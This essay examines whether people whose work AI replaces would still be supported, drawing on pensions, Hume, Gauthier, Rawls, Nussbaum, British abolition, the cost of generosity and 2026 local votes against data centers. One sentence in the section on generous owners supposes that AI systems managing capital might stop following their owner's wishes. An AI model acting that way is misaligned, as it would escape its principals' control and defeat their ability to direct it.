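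The British law also excluded people who had habitually failed to work when they could, so Parliament treated the pension partly as a reward for past labor. People who had never had the chance to work could not claim support on that ground. They could still vote, but their votes would protect them only as long as officials and soldiers respected the result.

Family ties protect many retired people. A government that let a nurse's parents go hungry would anger the nurse, who might also have to leave work to look after them. Retired people therefore benefit from their children's work as well as their affection. If nobody's work had any value, children would still care about their parents, but they would have no wages to share and could not threaten to strike.

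Workers also expect to grow old. In 1958 the economist Paul Samuelson showed how each generation can gain by supporting the one before it. If each worker pays 20 to the retired, and each generation of workers is a quarter larger than the last, a worker will later receive 25, more than if she had kept the 20 in cash. If younger workers support only those who supported their own elders, a worker who refuses to pay will lose the 25.

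This pension arrangement always needs another generation of earners. If machines are going to take over all paid work, the last generation to earn wages can expect nothing in return for paying in, so it has no selfish reason to do so. The generation before it can then expect nothing either, and so on back to the present. A government could instead fund the pensions by taxing machines. But the machines' owners would not need a pension, though some might want insurance against losing their fortunes.

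Disability benefits rest partly on the same motive, because anyone can have an accident. The motive is weaker for supporting people born with severe disabilities, because healthy adults know they were not born with one, although their children could be.

Habit also protects people whose labor nobody needs. Once a pension exists, people plan their lives around it, and officials send it out every month without asking again whether old people deserve it. The political scientist Andrea Campbell has argued that Social Security made older Americans politically active by giving them an income to defend. This habit doesn't depend on the pensioners' work, but Social Security is funded largely by a tax on other people's wages. If wages disappeared, Congress would have to find another source of money, and that would reopen the argument about who should get what.

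Moral conviction probably explains much of the care that people with the most severe disabilities receive, because it does not depend on getting anything in return. But it can fail. In 1939 Nazi Germany began to murder disabled patients, using forms that recorded what work each patient could do. By August 1941 it had killed about 70,000 people in gas chambers.

That month the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen preached against the killings, appealing to both conscience and self-interest. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe in old age, and soldiers who came home disabled would be in danger. Hitler stopped the gassing three weeks later, although doctors went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Hitler had reason to avoid angering Catholics during the war because he needed them to fight.

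### What do people owe someone who has nothing to offer?

In *Of Justice*, part of a 1751 book on morals, David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak in body and mind to resist them. He thought people ought to treat these creatures gently out of humanity, but would not owe them justice. The creatures could have no property rights and would keep their possessions only as long as people allowed it.

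Hume believed that rules of justice exist because they are useful, so he asked when they would stop being useful. One case was unlimited abundance. If anyone could replace a stolen coat by reaching out for another, nobody would need a rule about who owned which coat. The other case was complete independence. If each person could survive and have children without help, Hume thought, people would have no reason to restrain themselves toward one another. In his account, justice spread from families to societies, and then between societies, as people found it useful to deal with each other.

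An owner of robots could be close to both of Hume's cases, but cheap goods would not make property useless while land remained scarce. Hume pointed out that people own whatever is in short supply, which in some countries was water and not land. He also knew that kindness was a poor substitute for justice. He wrote that Europeans' superior strength had tempted them to treat Native Americans as if they were creatures too weak to resist, and that they had then abandoned both justice and humane treatment.

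David Gauthier built a moral theory on mutual advantage in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He asked which limits on their own behavior self-interested people would accept if others accepted them too. If one farmer can produce 10 alone, another can produce 4, and together they can produce 20, cooperation gives them a surplus of 6. Both can gain if they agree on fair terms for dividing it and keep to those terms. If they could produce only 14 together, they would have no surplus to divide.

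Gauthier added that a person should not profit by leaving others worse off than they would have been without that person. The stronger farmer could therefore ignore the weaker one but not rob him. However, Gauthier justified this rule by arguing that people need it to cooperate willingly, so a farmer who wanted nobody's cooperation would have no selfish reason to follow it.

Gauthier accepted that the theory leaves out people born with severe disabilities. He thought old people were different because they had earned their benefits by working earlier. By this reasoning, workers replaced by AI would have earned their support, but their grandchildren would not have.

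Under Gauthier's theory, people lose their claims just when they become helpless. Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that most people think justice matters especially when one side is much stronger than the other. He preferred to judge a rule by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and someone with no bargaining power can still reasonably reject a rule that lets her starve.

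Martha Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, argued similarly that rich and poor countries are too unequal for a bargain between them to produce justice. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she argued that philosophers had confused the people who make the rules with the people the rules are for. Only some people can bargain, but they can make rules that protect everyone. Nussbaum starts from human dignity, which she thinks entitles people to health care, education and a say in politics whether or not they can give anything back.

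Peter Vanderschraaf defends mutual advantage as a basis for justice in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), arguing that critics wrongly assume a society built on it would protect only those who contribute to the surplus. He later developed the idea into a theory, which Eriksson explains in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022). In this theory, justice consists of the principles that rational, self-interested people would choose to settle their partly conflicting interests.

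Selfish people could protect someone who cannot work if their dealings with each other depended on it. For example, two farmers might each gain 10 a season by dealing with each other and each pay 2 a season to support a disabled neighbor. If either stops paying, the other will stop dealing with him. A farmer who stopped paying would save 2 now but lose a net gain of 8 in every later season. With a discount factor of 0.8, that loss is worth 4 × 8 = 32 today, so both keep paying.

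The economist Robert Sugden replies that such a custom is not mutually advantageous, so on Hume's theory it creates duties of humanity, not justice. In the example, both farmers would be better off if they kept trading and let the neighbor starve. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the claim that the theory can never protect vulnerable people from the claim that it does not guarantee their protection. Vanderschraaf's argument answers only the first claim.

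The custom also depends on the farmers needing each other. If a machine let one of them earn more than 7.5 a season by working alone, he would do better to stop paying. The neighbor, who never worked, would then lose support because a machine had replaced someone else's work.

Barry and Nussbaum have the better account of what people owe each other, but a claim can be just without giving a selfish ruler any reason to respect it. Their arguments protect people only where those in power already want to act fairly.

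### A truce and an agreement on principle

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls contrasted two ways that people who disagree about religion or morality can tolerate each other under shared rules. In a modus vivendi, each side keeps the peace because it would lose too much by fighting, as in a treaty between rival states. In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the rules for moral reasons drawn from its own religion or philosophy, so it keeps supporting them even if it becomes strong enough to impose its views.

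Rawls's example of a truce was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe, when Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should suppress false religion. In France, the Edict of Nantes of 1598 let Protestants worship in many places and keep garrisons in dozens of towns. Royal armies had taken the last Protestant strongholds by 1629. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685, and about 200,000 Protestants fled.

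France's treatment of Jews in 1791 is closer to an agreement on principle. The National Assembly gave them equal citizenship, although they numbered only about 40,000 in a country of some 28 million and could not threaten anyone. They kept these rights, with some interruptions, until 1940, when Germany defeated France and the Vichy government began to strip them away. The principle had protected Jews even though they were weak, but it stopped protecting them once the people who believed in it were defeated.

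While power is balanced, a truce and an agreement on principle can look the same from outside, because both sides obey the rules in either case. Even the people involved may not know what they would do if they could safely break the rules. The long peace between groups in modern democracies therefore doesn't show whether they agree on principle or are only keeping a truce.

Rawls thought a truce could turn into an agreement on principle as people lived under fair rules and came to value them. This takes time, and AI might shift power within a few years.

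People who lost their jobs to AI would still be owed justice under Rawls's theory. He thought people owe justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, which means being able to understand fair terms and wanting to keep them. A worker does not lose this ability when a machine can do the job. But Rawls set aside the question of people too severely disabled to cooperate with others, and Nussbaum criticized him for leaving them for later.

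### Did moral conviction end the British slave trade?

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, when Britain was the leading slave-trading nation. If it did so mainly for moral reasons, then moral convictions can restrain powerful people even when they profit from mistreating others.

The historian Eric Williams gave an economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the sugar colonies had been declining since the American Revolution and produced more sugar than they could sell, while British manufacturers wanted free trade and resented the planters' protected market. On this account, the abolitionists won because powerful people no longer needed the slave economy.

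Seymour Drescher challenged this in *Econocide* (1977) with evidence that the slave trade was still profitable. The West Indies still accounted for about a fifth of Britain's overseas trade in the years before abolition. The revolution in Haiti had ruined their main competitor, and Britain had recently captured fertile land in Trinidad and Guiana that planters wanted slaves to clear, so the slave trade could have grown if Parliament had not abolished it.

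Public opinion had been turning against the slave trade for twenty years, although its supporters claimed that Africans were better off as slaves in the West Indies than at home. In 1792 nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against it, and hundreds of thousands stopped buying West Indian sugar. Most of them could not vote, and few had anything to gain. Manchester sent one of the largest petitions even though its mills spun cotton that slaves had grown. Britain later sent its navy to stop other countries' slave ships. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the whole effort, including the higher price of sugar, cost Britain nearly 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years.

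Drescher's evidence is hard to reconcile with a purely economic explanation, but self-interest still mattered. Sugar prices had fallen sharply by 1807, which may have weakened the planters' resistance. Parliament abolished slavery itself in 1833, soon after a large revolt in Jamaica had shown how dangerous it was to maintain. Parliament paid £20 million in compensation to the slaveholders but did not compensate the slaves.

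The abolitionists could put pressure on Parliament because they were customers and taxpayers, and many were respected in their towns. They used that influence for people who had almost none in Britain. If AI left only a few owners with influence, other people's convictions would matter much less. For such protection to continue, the owners would have to hold these convictions themselves or be open to persuasion by people they didn't need.

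### If generosity cost almost nothing

People would need much less conviction to help others if helping became cheap. If output grows tenfold and the population stays the same, giving everyone today's average income would cost a tenth of output. If output grows a hundredfold, it would cost 1 percent. Rich countries already spend about a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and other social programs, so they could support everyone with a smaller share of output than they spend now.

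However, people do not always give more as they get richer. In the early 1960s the main donor countries gave about half a percent of national income in foreign aid. By 2024 their income per person had roughly tripled, but they gave only about a third of a percent. The recipients cannot vote in the donors' elections, which may help explain why they get so much less than the donors' own pensioners.

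Today's average income might also buy a worse life if land and energy became scarce. Suppose the average person now spends $30,000 a year, including $10,000 on housing, food and other things that need a lot of land or energy. If these become ten times more expensive and everything else ten times cheaper, the same life would cost $100,000 + $2,000 = $102,000 a year. In an economy that produces $300,000 per person, supporting everyone at that level would take 34 percent of output instead of 10 percent.

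Generosity toward people whose labor nobody needs might require as much land in a richer economy as it does now. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, and economic growth elsewhere would not reduce the share people used if they still needed the same fields to feed them. AI might find ways to grow food in much less space, but the owners of AI would also find new uses for the land.

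Competition could penalize the generous too. Two countries of equal size that reinvest everything they produce might each grow by 30 percent a year. If one of them begins to give away a tenth of its output every year, its growth falls to 27 percent, and after fifty years it is less than a third of its rival's size.

But a country that gives away a fixed amount loses far less. If it gives away a tenth of its first year's output every year and never raises the payment, it will always be at least nine-tenths of its rival's size. Competition is therefore a much better argument against sharing all future growth than against keeping everyone at today's standard of living. However, the payment could stay fixed only if land and energy did not keep getting more expensive. A country at war also might not feel able to spare even a tenth.

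A generous owner also has to stay in control of the capital. AI systems that manage it might stop following the owner's wishes, a government might confiscate it, or the owner's heirs might be less kind. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that control passes to someone who doesn't care, the chance that a generous owner is still in charge after fifty years is only 36 percent.

Having several generous owners would help. If ten such owners could each support everyone and faced this risk independently, there would be about a 99 percent chance that at least one would still be in charge. But one war or coup could remove them all.

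### Voting against data centers

People do not have to rely on gifts if they control something that the owners of AI want. On November 3, 2026, American towns and counties voted on 41 local measures about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that developers lost 40 of these votes. Voters passed 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

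Voters worried about the noise from data centers and the water, electricity and land they use (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Citizens, rather than elected officials, initiated more than half of the measures (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Within days, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its ban on new applications until June 2027, one of several such steps (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

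These voters had leverage without having to threaten a strike, because a data center needs land, water and electricity in a particular place, and the law gives residents a say in what companies build there. Residents could use the same leverage to demand a share of a data center's income in return for their permission.

A single town has limited leverage because a developer can build in the next one. State governments could also overrule local bans, as some have overruled local limits on housing, though Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) calls this unlikely because data centers are so unpopular. The votes also have force only if officials and courts uphold them.

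A lawsuit in Trenton, Ohio, is testing whether residents can set terms for a data center after their city has approved it. About 80 percent of the city's voters chose to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power. Nine days later, the developer Prologis, which is building a data center there designed for 250 megawatts, sued the city. Prologis argues that the ban cannot apply because the city had already approved its project and the company has spent more than $42 million on it. If the court agrees, residents elsewhere will know that they have to set their terms before their city issues permits.
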